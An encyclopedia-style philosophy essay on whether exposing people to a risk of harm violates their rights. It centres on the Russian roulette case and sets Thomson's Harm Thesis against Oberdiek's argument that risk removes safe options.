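# Whether exposing people to a risk of harm violates their rights

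## What it means to put someone at risk and to have a right

The ethics of risk is the study of when people may expose others to a chance of harm. Almost everything people do carries some risk to others, including driving to work and cooking supper in the flat below a neighbour's. Philosophers largely agree on which of these acts are permissible but disagree about why, and in particular about whether a person has a right not to be put at risk by others, in addition to her right not to be injured by them.

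Much of the argument relies on one example. A man puts a bullet in one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at the head of a sleeping woman and pulls the trigger. The hammer falls on an empty chamber, and the woman stays asleep and never finds out. In *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, Joseph Bowen (2022) makes the shooter her housemate and adds that he is content with his one round and will never play again, so no danger remains afterwards. If the gun has six chambers, the man exposed her to a one-in-six chance of death but did not injure her.

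This is a case of pure risk imposition, in which someone is exposed to a chance of harm, the harm never happens, and the person never learns of the risk. Real cases usually also involve other things, such as fear, a wound or a hospital bill. Here there is only the risk, so if the sleeper has a complaint, it must be about the risk.

### Acting wrongly, wronging someone and harming someone

Whether the man acted wrongly, whether he wronged the sleeper in particular, and whether he harmed her are separate questions, though they are easily confused. Thomas Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, separates them with a more everyday case. Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who is unaware of her. We can ask whether her driving is objectionable, and many plausible accounts add that she wrongs Adam. It is a further question whether the risk itself harmed him.

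Participants in the debate agree that the roulette player acts wrongly. On the usual counterfactual test, one person harms another by making her worse off than she would otherwise have been. By this test the player does not harm the sleeper, because her life goes exactly as it would have gone if he had stayed out of her room. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose discussion in *The Realm of Rights* (1990) set the terms of the debate, considers the reply that people would rather suffer a bruise than run a small risk of death, so the risk must be at least as bad for them as the bruise. She answers that this preference does not make the risk a harm. Some philosophers, including John Oberdiek, do count the risk itself as a harm.

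The dispute is sharpest over whether the man wronged the sleeper. Bowen argues that he did because she would feel wronged if she found out, whereas a stranger reading about it might only judge that he had behaved badly. The lack of harm doesn't rule this out. In another of Bowen's cases, an airline attendant refuses to let a passenger board out of dislike for her, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone on it. The refusal saved the passenger's life, but it still seems to breach her rights. However, the sleeper's imagined resentment isn't enough to show that she had a right, since people can resent a wrongful act that singled them out whether or not it breached a right of theirs.

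### Claims and constraints

The kind of right at issue is a claim that one person has against another that the other do, or not do, something. Thomson's plainest example is the claim each of us has that others not break our nose. The criminal law recognises that claim, but people would have it even if no law did. Every claim is paired with a directed duty, which is a duty owed to the person who has the claim. *Perspectivism and Rights* (Daniele Bruno, 2025) gives the standard view that one person has a right that another not do something exactly when the other owes it to her not to do it.

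People do not always have to honour another person's right. David McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, gives the case of a man who suddenly needs a small dose of a drug to save his life. The only supply belongs to a woman who has plenty and is away on holiday. He may take what he needs, even though she has a right that he not take it.

Someone who thinks that rights are absolute can resist this description in two ways, and McCarthy rejects both. The first is to say that the owner only ever had a right that nobody take her drug *impermissibly*. That is true but unhelpful, because we can then no longer use the right to explain when taking the drug is permissible. The second is to write the emergency into the right as an exception, so that the man breaches nothing. But he surely owes her compensation afterwards, as he would not if the drug had never been hers. The simplest explanation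 of why he owes it is that he acted against her right with good enough reason.

In Thomson's terms, to *infringe* a claim is to act against it, justifiably or not, and to *violate* it is to infringe it without sufficient justification. The man infringes the owner's claim with sufficient justification, so he does not violate it. Thomson also reserves the phrase "wronging someone" for violations, so in her usage he does not wrong the owner either.

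Thomson and McCarthy both start from the rough idea that infringing a right is permissible when the good it does *sufficiently* outweighs the burden on the right-holder. Slightly outweighing it is not enough. What counts as sufficient depends on the good at stake and on the size of the burden. Suppose a man wants to take a drug that belongs to someone else. He would have to leave it alone if he wanted it only for a little pleasure, like that of a glass of wine, or if the owner needed it to save her own life.

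Claims give rise to deontological constraints because overriding a claim takes more than a bare surplus of good. Such a constraint is a moral bar on treating people in certain ways that holds even when breaking it would do somewhat more good. Thomson asks whether one may cause a person pain to spare five others comparable pain. Someone who cared only about the total amount of pain would say yes, but she thinks the answer is plainly no. A constraint is absolute if it holds whatever the stakes, and overridable if it gives way when they are high enough. Even Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher who held that one may not infringe a right to prevent a larger number of infringements, left room for exceptions to avert what he called "catastrophic moral horror".

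Every claim constrains somebody, but there may also be constraints that don't rest on anyone's claim. Morality might forbid gambling with people's lives even if none of them has a right against it, so those who deny that the sleeper has a right against risk can still accept such a prohibition.

### Risk by the facts, by the evidence and by belief

"Risk" is ambiguous too. A chance of harm can depend on the facts, on the evidence a reasonable person would have when acting, or on what the agent believes. An example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, retold in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Michael Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty*, illustrates the differences. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs with which to treat John's skin complaint. Drug A would in fact be best for him, Jill believes drug B would be best, and the evidence available to her favours drug C. The drug with the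 least risk of a poor result is therefore A by the facts, B by her beliefs and C by the evidence.

In the roulette case, whether there was any risk at all depends on which standard we use. Given all the facts, the sleeper was safe once the cylinder had stopped, because the hammer was going to fall on an empty chamber. Given the evidence, her chance of death was one in six. Given the shooter's own beliefs, it could have been anything, including zero if he had persuaded himself that he was too lucky to kill anyone. Few would want his self-deception to determine what he may do to her, which is one reason the serious dispute is between the standards based on facts and on evidence.

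Thomson's own usage falls in between. She puts the chance of being shot in Russian roulette at the number of bullets divided by the number of chambers, which ignores where the bullet actually is. But she also describes a man who flips his light switch and, through a series of coincidences nobody could have foreseen, releases a flash of electricity in the house next door. His neighbour happens not to be in its path. She says that if the coincidences were already in place, the man imposed a high risk, although no evidence pointed to it. Her measure of risk seems to depend on only some of the facts, those that make up the physical set-up.

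Philosophers disagree about rights in the same way. Suppose a host puts sugar in a guest's tea at her request, and the sugar contains a poison nobody could have detected. On a fact-relative view of rights, he infringes her right not to be harmed, though no one could blame him. Thomson holds this view, and points out that it would be odd to tell someone he will violate a right if we warn him of the danger but not if we keep quiet. On an evidence-relative view, the host infringes no right. Zimmerman holds that both duties and rights depend on the available evidence. Jonathan Quong, in his abstract for the Aristotelian Society's *The morality of defensive harm*, rejects the fact-relative view and argues that our rights against harm depend on what we can reasonably demand of others. Bowen objects that, on an evidence-relative view, people would gain or lose rights depending on what others are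 in a position to know.

Bruno answers that people have both kinds of right. He imagines a man who reads his flatmate's diary because her identical twin, whom he didn't know existed, has posed as her and given him permission. He infringes her right to privacy but shows her no disrespect. Now suppose the flatmate herself has freely consented, but he suspects she did so under duress and reads the diary anyway. He doesn't infringe her right to privacy, but she can still feel wronged because he was willing to take the chance. Bruno thinks an actual breach calls for compensation for the damage, while the mere risk of one calls for an apology.

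The sleeper's case resembles the one in which the flatmate had consented. If her only right is a fact-relative right against harm, the man did not infringe it, because the chamber was empty. Those who think he infringed some right of hers must either treat the evidence as relevant or, like Bowen, consider only the facts but include how easily the gun could have fired.

### What a right would add

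Even if the man acted wrongly in any case, it matters whether he also infringed a right, because much else follows from having a right. McCarthy's method is to ask which rights would best explain what we already believe about what people may do. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, looks in the roulette case for what he calls the "telltale signs" of an infringement.

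A right would, among other things, give the sleeper a complaint of her own. Anyone may criticise the man, but if he owed it to her not to pull the trigger, she has a standing that a bystander lacks to demand that he refrain, and to demand an answer if he did not.

Consent works similarly. A researcher may expose a volunteer to radiation if she agrees but not if she refuses, unless the good at stake is great enough to override her refusal. McCarthy takes this power to permit or refuse as a sign that she has a right against the exposure itself. He allows that people need not ask permission when asking would be too burdensome, as it often is when an activity imposes a tiny risk on very many people.

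Rights also distinguish the wrongs that people may resist by force from those they may not. People ought not to be rude, but nobody may knock a rude man down to stop him. Smith thinks the sleeper or a third party could use even extreme force against the roulette player, and that the state could punish him severely afterwards. This is good evidence that the sleeper has a right, though it is less clear which one. A bystander who wrestles the gun away does not know where the bullet is, and could appeal to the sleeper's claim not to be shot without supposing that she also has a claim not to be put at risk.

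Compensation fits the roulette case worst. The man who took the drug owes its owner for what he used, but it is hard to say what the roulette player owes a woman who has lost nothing. McCarthy concedes that in almost every familiar case, the person who must compensate another has actually harmed her.

Last, small benefits do not easily outweigh rights. No amount of fun for the shooter, or for an audience, could justify the game. Some philosophers describe rights as trumps for this reason. Thomson resists the image but allows that they may be "high cards". Smith treats all such signs of a right as evidence that can mislead, which seems correct, but the roulette case shows enough of them that anyone who denies the sleeper a right against risk needs to explain them.

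### The three theses

Thomson gave the competing positions the names that philosophers still use.

The Harm Thesis is that people have a claim against others not to be caused harm by them. Thomson defends it, and McCarthy thinks any plausible theory of rights will include something very like it. Zimmerman rejects it because an agent may have no evidence of the harm an act will cause.

The Risk Thesis is that people have a claim that others not impose risks of harm on them, however small. McCarthy defends the full thesis and Zimmerman a narrower version. Oberdiek also argues for a right against risk, while Thomson declines to accept the thesis. Smith accepts a right against risk but thinks the thesis is mistaken if "risk" means probability, since making toast carries some minute probability of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, and the neighbour has no right that anyone go without toast.

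One can accept both theses, as McCarthy does. He and Thomson disagree about whether the Harm Thesis is enough by itself. If it is, the roulette player did not infringe any claim of the sleeper's, and what he did must be wrong for some other reason.

The High-Risk Thesis is that people have claims only against the imposition of high risks of harm. It seems like the natural compromise because it would give people a claim in the revolver case but not in the toaster case. Thomson raises the thesis but does not rely on it, asking how high a risk must be to count as high. McCarthy and Smith reject it, partly because Russian roulette could be played with enough chambers to bring the risk below any threshold. Other philosophers have since defended more elaborate forms of the thesis.

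## Thomson's case for a right against harm but not against risk

Thomson's defence of the Harm Thesis starts from a version of the light-switch case in which somebody gets hurt, which she calls Day's End. A man comes home at nine every evening and flips the switch in his hallway. One evening, through unforeseeable coincidences, flipping the switch causes a flash of lightning next door that badly burns his neighbour.

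The Harm Thesis implies that the man infringed his neighbour's claim not to be harmed. Many people will resist this because he was not at fault, and they may think that infringing a claim requires fault. Thomson devotes much of her defence of the thesis to arguing against this requirement.

### Harm without fault

People sometimes infringe claims that they cannot honour. For example, a manufacturer contracts to supply a hundred widgets to each of two companies and then finds, through no fault of his own, that he can make only a hundred in time. Each company has a claim to its widgets, so he will infringe at least one claim whatever he does.

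Thomson also appeals to how we use the word "ought". A father thinks as carefully as he can about how to treat his baby's fever and concludes that he should starve the baby. The baby dies. A doctor might tell him that it wasn't his fault, but would add that he ought not to have starved the baby. Thomson concludes that what people ought to do depends on the facts, even when they can't be blamed for getting the facts wrong. Other things being equal, people ought to respect the claims others have against them, so claims must depend on the facts as well.

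In Day's End, the man ought not to flip the switch, simply because flipping it will burn his neighbour. If flipping it would also save five lives, he could do so if the burn were very minor, but not if it would disable the neighbour permanently. If there were time, he ought to ask the neighbour's permission first. These are the usual signs of a claim, and they are present even though the man knows nothing of the danger. Only the duty to compensate afterwards is missing, and Thomson replies that whether someone owes compensation depends on several things, including whether he was at fault.

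Thomson also argues that if the man had known about the coincidences and flipped the switch anyway, he would clearly have infringed a claim. She asks how the neighbour could have a claim that the man not flip the switch *culpably* if he has no claim that the man not flip it at all. This argument is less secure, because some claims seem to depend on the other person's state of mind. For example, people have a claim that others not lie to them, but they don't have a claim that others never tell them anything false.

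The Harm Thesis covers a great deal because Thomson puts few limits on what counts as causing harm. In one of her examples, a man says "Hot enough for you?" to his neighbour on a hot day, and the neighbour, in a rage, shoots the postman in the foot. She holds that the man who made the remark caused the postman's injury and infringed the postman's claim. Someone who finds this absurd could keep the Harm Thesis but take a narrower view of causing harm, on which a remark does not cause what someone else then chooses to do.

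Thomson decides not to use one argument for the Harm Thesis, which starts from an observation by the philosopher Bernard Williams. He noted that people feel terrible about harm they have caused blamelessly, and that we would think less of them if they didn't. According to the argument, they feel this way because they infringed a claim. But suppose a woman wakes to find that someone left a baby on her doorstep overnight and that it has died of cold. She will feel much the same, yet Thomson thinks she infringed no claim, since nobody has a claim to be saved.

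### A log in the road

The Harm Thesis does not cover cases in which no harm occurs. In Log (no harm), a landowner clearing his land throws a log into the public highway, not caring where it goes. A man who walks to work that way every morning sees it in time and doesn't trip. If he had tripped and broken an arm, the landowner would have infringed his claim not to be harmed. The landowner seems to have acted wrongly even though the man was not harmed. The Risk Thesis would explain why, and Thomson admits that it would be a "boon" to moral theorists if it were true.

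One way to argue for the Risk Thesis is to derive it from the Harm Thesis. Thomson says that a person is at a *disadvantage* when someone has made it probable that something bad will happen to him. If putting people at a disadvantage were a way of harming them, then imposing a risk would infringe their claim not to be harmed. But the only support for counting disadvantage as harm is the preference for a bruise over a small risk of death. Thomson rejects that preference as evidence of harm, and the man who walked past the log is no worse off for having been at risk.

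Thomson's main doubt about the thesis is that the landowner would infringe far too many claims with a single log. The log posed a risk to the man who walks that way every morning and to people who use the road occasionally. It also posed a very small risk to a man who was in Hong Kong that day, because he might have changed his plans, flown in and gone for a walk. If every risk infringes a claim, however small the risk, the landowner infringed a claim of everyone in the universe who could have reached that road. Thomson says only that we might prefer a theory of rights that avoids this conclusion.

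That does not refute the Risk Thesis, since someone who accepts it can reply that most of these claims are extremely weak. Thomson's own theory allows for weak claims, because she holds that the worse an infringement makes things for the claim holder, the stronger the justification it needs. The log made things hardly any worse for the man in Hong Kong, so on this principle almost any reason for throwing it would have been enough to override his claim. But if this reply is correct, having a right would often mean very little.

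The High-Risk Thesis would avoid positing so many claims, but Thomson has two doubts about it. One is that "high" has no clear boundary. Perhaps the log posed a high risk to the daily walker but not to the occasional ones, but there seems to be no way to decide where the line falls. The other doubt is about how to measure the risk. The size of a risk depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is, so a one-in-ten chance of a bruise is a much smaller risk than a one-in-ten chance of death. Roulette threatens one particular harm, death, but the log could have bruised the walker, broken his arm, or broken his neck. Thomson concludes that there is no such thing as *the* harm the landowner risked, and therefore no such thing as the size of the risk.

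The standard solution to the problem of measurement is to multiply the probability of each possible injury by its severity and add the results. Suppose the log carried a 1-in-100 chance of a bruise and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a broken neck, and that a broken neck is 10,000 times as bad as a bruise. The expected harm is then 0.01 + 1 = 1.01 bruises. Thomson measures the advantage of a chance of something good in much the same way, by multiplying the increase in its probability by its value. The vagueness of "high" is harder to deal with, because we can know that the expected harm is 1.01 bruises without knowing whether that is enough to give someone a claim.

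Thomson has another reason for doubt, which goes back to her earlier essay *Some Questions about Government Regulation of Behavior*. If the landowner infringed a claim of the walker's, we would expect him to owe some compensation, but he does not seem to owe anything for a log the walker didn't trip over.

This argument is not decisive either, because some infringements cause no loss to compensate. On Thomson's view, hitting someone with a log infringes a claim against bodily intrusion even if it does him no harm. Property rights can also be infringed without harm. *Liability and Fault in Reasonableness and Risk* (Steel 2025) discusses the legal theorist Gregory Keating's view that an owner should receive at least nominal damages for some interferences with his property that leave him better off. Keating argues that refusing them would amount to denying that he owned it. McCarthy also denies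 that the usual link between compensation and harm rules out a right against risk.

### Why roulette is wrong if it infringes no claim

If the sleeper has no claim against being put at risk, something else must explain why it is wrong to play roulette on her. Thomson thinks it is enough that the player imposed a high risk of harm and nothing in the circumstances made doing so permissible.

We think about chances of doing good in a similar way. Suppose that kicking a stranger will very probably save a patient's life. Someone kicks the stranger, but the patient dies anyway. The kick still seems to have been permissible, because it was so likely to save a life. If a chance of benefit can make an act permissible even though the benefit never comes, then an act can also be impermissible because of a chance of harm that never comes about. Thomson admits that she knows of no good argument either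 way about the kick, and relies on the fact that we naturally think it was permissible.

Her explanation leads her to a surprising conclusion about the version of Day's End in which the lightning misses the neighbour. She holds that the man acted wrongly because he imposed a high risk on the neighbour without justification, even though he had no way of knowing about the risk. She attributes our reluctance to agree to a lingering belief that people act wrongly only if they are at fault.

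Thomson explains Log (no harm) differently. In her view, throwing the log was wrong because the law forbids people to dump logs in the road, and it does so partly because the danger to everyone would grow if they were free to do it. The risk to the daily walker cannot be what made it wrong, since the chance that the log would injure even him was small. She thinks the landowner would have done nothing wrong by throwing his log onto a stretch of highway that the town had set aside for debris, even if someone chose to walk there every day.

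But the debris road example changes more than the law, because people who walk through an official dump know the danger and have chosen to accept it. A better test would be a road in a place with no law about debris, where walkers expect the way to be clear. Throwing logs there without caring who might trip still seems wrong. If it is, the danger to the walkers matters whether or not there is a law.

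The explanation of roulette also relies on the word "high", which Thomson thought too unclear to define a claim. The vagueness matters less here, because a risk can count more heavily against an act the higher it is, without any cut-off. But roulette seems wrong even when the risk is very low. Smith imagines a player who chooses at random from a hundred thousand six-chamber revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet. The chance of death is one in 600,000, and the game is still clearly wrong. Smith points out that any ethics of risk has to distinguish this game from everyday activities like making toast, whether or not it includes a right against risk. He traces one proposal to Thomson's earlier essay, that only the roulette player intends to impose the risk.

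It is also unclear why a large enough benefit couldn't justify the game. Thomson argues that small benefits to many people cannot add up to a justification for infringing one person's claim, but on her view the sleeper has no claim against the risk. If the risk is only a disadvantage to be weighed against other people's advantages, the enjoyment of a large enough audience might outweigh it. To rule this out, Thomson would need a constraint against gambling with people's lives that does not come from their claims.

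### The stove and the duty nobody could know about

Philosophers have also criticised the other half of Thomson's view, that people can infringe claims because of facts they could not have known. In an earlier paper, *Imposing Risks*, she imagined turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She held that she ought not to have caused the death, but that it was permissible to turn on the stove. Zimmerman argues in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006) that these cannot both be true. He accepts that turning on the stove was permissible, and therefore denies that she ought not to have caused the death.

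The two claims are hard to combine because turning on the stove was how she caused the death. In her later book, Thomson avoids the inconsistency in the opposite way to Zimmerman. She holds that if one person has a claim that another not bring about a result, he also has a claim that the other not do anything that would bring it about. She also says that the man in Day's End ought not to flip the switch. By the same reasoning, the person who turned on the stove ought not to have done so.

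A common objection is that a duty like this cannot guide anyone. The man in Day's End could examine his light switch carefully and still find no reason to leave it alone. Thomson considers the argument that the kick must have been permissible because it would have been terrible to tell someone at the time that she ought not to do it. She replies that a statement can be terrible to make and still be true. This seems right, and it applies to the light switch too. If a neighbour somehow knew about the wiring and said "you ought not to flip that", the statement would be true and useful.

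Her reply is less helpful when people know that they are ignorant of something important. The roulette player knows that he doesn't know where the bullet is. In fact, the bullet is not in the firing position, so pulling the trigger will harm nobody. A duty not to cause harm therefore doesn't rule out the act, which is wrong because of what he doesn't know. Bruno thinks evidence-relative views about what we ought to do have an important advantage because they can explain why acts are wrong when ignorance makes them reckless.

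Thomson can still condemn the roulette player because she lets actual probabilities, rather than anyone's estimates, affect what people ought to do. But this is difficult to apply consistently. She counts the risk from the light switch as high if the coincidences were already in place. In roulette, if the chamber is empty, it is already empty before the player pulls the trigger, so by the same standard there was no risk. She could treat the spin as part of the act, since the chance of death was one in six before the cylinder stopped. But that would not cover a player who picks up a revolver someone else has already spun, and he seems to act just as wrongly. Oberdiek avoids the problem by making the right against risk depend on the evidence.

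Zimmerman's view also faces an objection. Bruno gives the example of Fang, who falls ill abroad and has a fatal allergy to penicillin. She tries to warn the doctor, but they share no language, and the doctor takes her distress as a plea for urgent treatment. All the evidence available to the doctor favours penicillin. If Fang's right to good treatment depends on that evidence, she has a right to be given the drug that will kill her.

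Bruno also considers slaveholders in the ancient Hittite kingdom. Suppose their culture made it impossible for them to see that slavery was wrong. If rights depend on what the person with the duty could know, and this includes moral knowledge, as Zimmerman allows, then the slaves had no right against the slaveholders to be free. A slave who concluded that he had such a right would have been mistaken.

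Self-defence also seems to support fact-relative rights. Suppose a man is about to injure a passer-by because he wrongly believes she is attacking him. Most people think she may defend herself, even though he is acting reasonably on his evidence. Steel adds that if she could stop him only by throwing a chest containing £10,000 of his money at him, she would presumably be allowed to. If he did injure her, and the same sum would undo the harm, it is then unclear why he should not have to pay it afterwards.

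Some philosophers accept some fact-relative rights but not a fact-relative right against accidental harm. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein distinguishes using what belongs to someone else from causing damage as a side effect. On his view, if I take your coat because I reasonably think it is mine, I still wrong you, but whether I wrong you by accidentally harming you depends partly on whether I could reasonably have foreseen the danger. Steel doubts that this distinction holds up, because people's interest in not being injured seems important enough to justify the same protection. Bowen (2025), in *Rights*, also concludes that rights depend on the facts, although he thinks this view faces its own difficult problem.

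It may even be possible that turning on the stove was permissible and also infringed the neighbour's right. This seems impossible if a right always gives other people some reason to respect it, since nobody could have known of any reason to leave the stove alone. Bruno argues that a right can exist without giving anyone such a reason. He agrees with Thomson that it is sometimes permissible to infringe a right for a good enough reason, and adds that it can also be permissible because the person could not have known the right was at stake.

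On this view, the neighbour could have demanded that she leave the stove off, and she might owe an explanation or compensation for what happened. A drawback is that some duties would give the people who have them no reason to fulfil them. But someone who held this view could accept the Harm Thesis without accepting Thomson's claim that what we ought to do depends on facts we could not have known.

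### The sleeper's own complaint

Even a complete defence of the Harm Thesis would not settle whether the roulette player infringed one of the sleeper's rights. Smith thinks he did, because the sleeper would see his act as a violation of her rights and not just as something he ought not to have done.

Thomson can explain part of this reaction. On her account, the act was wrong because it endangered the sleeper, so the sleeper's objection differs from that of a bystander who was never in danger. But because Thomson reserves "wronging" for violations of claims, she must say that the man acted wrongly because he endangered the sleeper, yet did not wrong the sleeper.

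Thomson could reply that some duties concern a person without being owed to that person. If I promise you to look after your son, my duty concerns him but I owe it to you. But you can release me from that promise, whereas a researcher who wants to expose a volunteer to radiation needs the volunteer's own permission. Thomson could count consent among the circumstances that make a risk permissible, but she would then have to explain why the volunteer's consent makes the risk permissible. Those who believe in a right against risk can say that the volunteer has waived her right.

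## Oberdiek's argument that risk takes away safe options

Rights usually protect something that people can lose, so anyone who thinks the sleeper has a right against risk has to say what the roulette player took from her. John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, thinks the player took away some of her safe options. He first argued for a right against risk in *Towards a Right Against Risking* (2009). In *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), he asked why exposing people to risk needs a justification at all. Lawyers argue about which risks are careless, but they assume that imposing a risk can be wrong.

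Oberdiek argues that a risk itself does a kind of harm to the person exposed to it. He doesn't rely on the further harm a risk may lead to, because pure risks, which never lead to such harm, seem to wrong people too. He follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that to harm someone is to set back one of their interests, meaning one of the things that make up their well-being.

It is not easy to find an interest that the roulette player set back. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, thinks we should test for harm by comparing a person's condition after an act with her condition before it, rather than with how she would otherwise have fared. In one American case, two separate fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. On Perry's test, whoever started one of the fires harmed the owner, even though the owner would have lost the house anyway.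 But the sleeper is not harmed on Perry's test either, because her body, property and peace of mind are just as they were before the game. Oberdiek therefore needs to identify a less obvious interest.

### How large the risk is

Oberdiek (2017), in *Imposing Risk*, points out that people create most of the risks of modern life, from fast cars to industrial chemicals, and so have to answer for them. To do that, they need a way to judge how large a risk is. If its size depended on the agent's own beliefs, we could not fault a driver who ignored clear evidence of danger. Using the frequency of accidents instead would require deciding which accidents to count. Kenneth Simons, reviewing the book in Jotwell, an online law journal, gives the example of a man's chance of dying in a car crash. He may be an American man, an actor born in Indiana and a regular smoker, and the figure for American men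 may differ from those for the other two groups.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Oberdiek's solution, "epistemic contractualism", is that people owe it to one another to describe the risks they impose in terms they could justify to everyone affected. They must use the evidence a reasonable person would have, and take reasonable care to investigate before they act. They must also give each risk its "gravest characterization", so that nobody can make a danger look small by averaging it over people who hardly face it. For example, someone assessing the dangers of a West Virginia coal mine should consider the risk to the miners, not the lower average risk to everyone who lives in coal country.

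On this approach, the sleeper's chance of death is one in six. The player can't lower the figure by describing her as one of the millions of people in bed that night, almost all of whom will wake up safely. He also can't lower it by objecting that a careful person would have looked in the cylinder and seen that the next chamber was empty. He didn't look, and it would be perverse to let him benefit from an investigation he never made.

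Simons finds it unclear whether the demand for the gravest description requires us to consider the higher risk to miners who are inattentive, were already ill, or choose not to use safety equipment. There has to be a limit, because with enough detail any risk that leads to harm becomes a certainty. The player's ignorance provides a limit in the roulette case, but a mine's managers may know which miners are careless or ill. Simons also doubts that we should always favour the person at risk. Most people are drivers as well as pedestrians, and a rule that exaggerates the danger of driving could leave them worse off overall.

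### The hidden trap

Oberdiek bases his argument on an interest in autonomy, drawing on Joseph Raz's work. Raz holds that people live autonomously only if they have a variety of acceptable options. If someone sets a hidden trap on a path, a walker who turns the other way is not hurt and never learns of the trap, but she still lacks the option of walking down that path safely.

Oberdiek argues that other risks also take away safe options. A drunk driver makes it unsafe for a pedestrian to step into the road, even if the pedestrian stays on the pavement. *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (Placani 2017) quotes a passage from Oberdiek's 2009 article in which a bullet flies just past a man's head without his noticing. One move to the left would have killed him, and Oberdiek concludes that the shot restricted the man's freedom to move safely.

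If having acceptable options is part of living well, losing some of them is a setback even for someone who doesn't notice. Oberdiek calls this a "nonmaterial" harm. Many people similarly think that a betrayal is bad for someone who never discovers it. Simons supports the idea with an example from John Locke, in which a man wakes up in a locked room and stays willingly because he enjoys talking with someone there, although he couldn't leave if he wanted to.

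Oberdiek concedes that not every risk does this kind of harm. A trap in a remote forest, for example, takes nothing away from someone who lives and works in a city. This would help him with Thomson's example of the log in the road, which slightly endangered a man who was in Hong Kong that day. Walking down that road was hardly one of the man's options, so the log did not take one away.

### From lost options to a right

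On Raz's theory of rights, a person has a right when one of her interests is important enough to put others under a duty. The interest in having safe options may well be that important. But people also have an interest in being able to drive, build and cook, which all make some of other people's options less safe. Oberdiek therefore thinks that we have to work out which risks are permissible before we can conclude what rights people have, rather than start from a right against risk.

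Oberdiek uses a contractualist test, which asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allowed the activity. Each person compares what she would gain from the principle with what she would lose. The sleeper gains nothing from roulette and could lose her life, so she can reasonably reject any principle that allows it. Thomson's view left open whether a large enough audience could justify the game. Under Oberdiek's test it could not, because the risk to the sleeper's life is compared with each spectator's loss of an evening's entertainment, not with the combined pleasure of a thousand spectators.

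The test might seem to forbid too much, since Amish farmers who reject modern transport could complain that traffic endangers them without benefiting them. Oberdiek replies that we should judge driving together with every other activity that has the same risk profile, and that even the Amish benefit from some of these. Simons thinks this reply is promising but suspects that it brings back the practice of adding up benefits across different people, which Oberdiek criticises elsewhere.

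The reply also makes it harder to condemn Smith's version of roulette, in which the chance of death is only one in 600,000. Many ordinary activities carry a risk of that size. Oberdiek can answer that these activities have worthwhile benefits and roulette has none, but people also go for drives just for fun. He would then have to say that the pleasure of driving counts as a benefit but the thrill of endangering someone does not. That is plausible, but it has little to do with how many safe options either activity takes away.

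Oberdiek concludes that people have a right not to be exposed to *impermissible* risk. On this view, a neighbour has no right that others not make toast, and Oberdiek drops Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. McCarthy objected that rights of this form cannot explain when an act is permissible. Oberdiek can accept this, since he uses the contractualist test, not the right, to explain permissibility. But he can't say, as McCarthy does about the man who takes the drug, that someone who acted permissibly owes compensation because he infringed a right.

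### What the sleeper loses

The trap example is persuasive because there is a particular place where the walker can't safely step. The roulette case has no obvious equivalent. The sleeper isn't choosing anything when the player pulls the trigger, and Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, asks which valuable option she loses. She may lose the option of lying safely in bed, but that seems a poor description of what is wrong with aiming a gun at her.

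Oberdiek could reply that death would have taken away every option the sleeper had. Bowen answers that this shows only that she was at risk of losing her options, not that she lost them. He imagines a woman who must choose between two doors, each leading to a further choice. Someone has secretly locked door B, but she happens to choose door A. Even if the lock spoiled her first choice, it didn't affect her second. In the same way, the sleeper wakes up with all her options still available.

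Anthony Sebok, who reviewed Oberdiek's 2012 article for Jotwell, argues that saying risk "limits" options is doubly metaphorical. Some risks only make a bad result more likely, without reducing the number of choices a person has. If we then say that these risks limit her autonomy by making her plans more likely to fail, it is unclear what she has lost once the danger has passed without disrupting them. Sebok imagines someone who fires a revolver at a person eating dinner and hits an empty chamber, which leaves the diner with all the options he had before.

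Sebok's point about timing is not decisive, because a loss can be real even if it is temporary. The man in Locke's room was unfree while the door was locked, even if someone unlocked it before he got up. Sebok's other point is more damaging, and Simons has a good example of it. A surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient, and it could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does. The patient is clearly at risk, but none of his choices makes the danger greater. Saying that all his options have become less safe would only be another way of saying that he might die.

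Counting lost options also gives the wrong results about how serious a risk is. Simons compares a gun that will kill a man only if he keeps still in his chair with a device that will kill him if he moves at all. The gun takes away only one option, while the device takes away all but one, yet firing the gun at him is far worse if he plans to sit there for a while.

Some people have no autonomy to lose. Placani gives the example of someone who fires at a person in a coma, and Bowen mentions babies and people with advanced dementia. Playing Russian roulette on any of them would be as wrong as playing it on a healthy adult. Bowen concedes that killing a baby would deprive it of the autonomous life it was going to have, but a baby who survives the game will still have that life.

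Despite these objections, losing safe options may be one reason among many for not putting people at risk, as Simons allows. But Oberdiek needed it to explain why pure risk is wrong in general, and it doesn't explain the example that started the debate.

Seth Lazar's account, which Bowen also discusses, seems to fit the sleeper better. Lazar says that people harm us if they avoidably make us depend on luck to escape wrongful harm. The sleeper did depend on luck. But one of Lazar's reasons for thinking such dependence harmful is that it gives people less control over their lives and so less autonomy, and a sleeping person has little control to lose.

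### A danger that was not there

Even when a risk does threaten a particular option, Oberdiek's argument faces a difficulty because he measures risk by evidence, and evidence can point to a danger that does not exist. A trap, by contrast, makes a path unsafe whatever anyone believes about it. In Rowe's example, Beth aims a revolver at Adam and tries to kill him. She reasonably believes that one of the six chambers holds a bullet, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. On her evidence, Adam has a one-in-six chance of death, but he actually has none. Rowe concludes that a risk of this kind exists only in Beth's mind and cannot set back any of Adam's interests.

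Judged by the facts, the sleeper was also in no danger once the cylinder had stopped. Oberdiek can say that the player put her at risk only if he judges risk by the evidence. But his claim that she lost a safe option depends on the facts, and on the facts she did not lose one.

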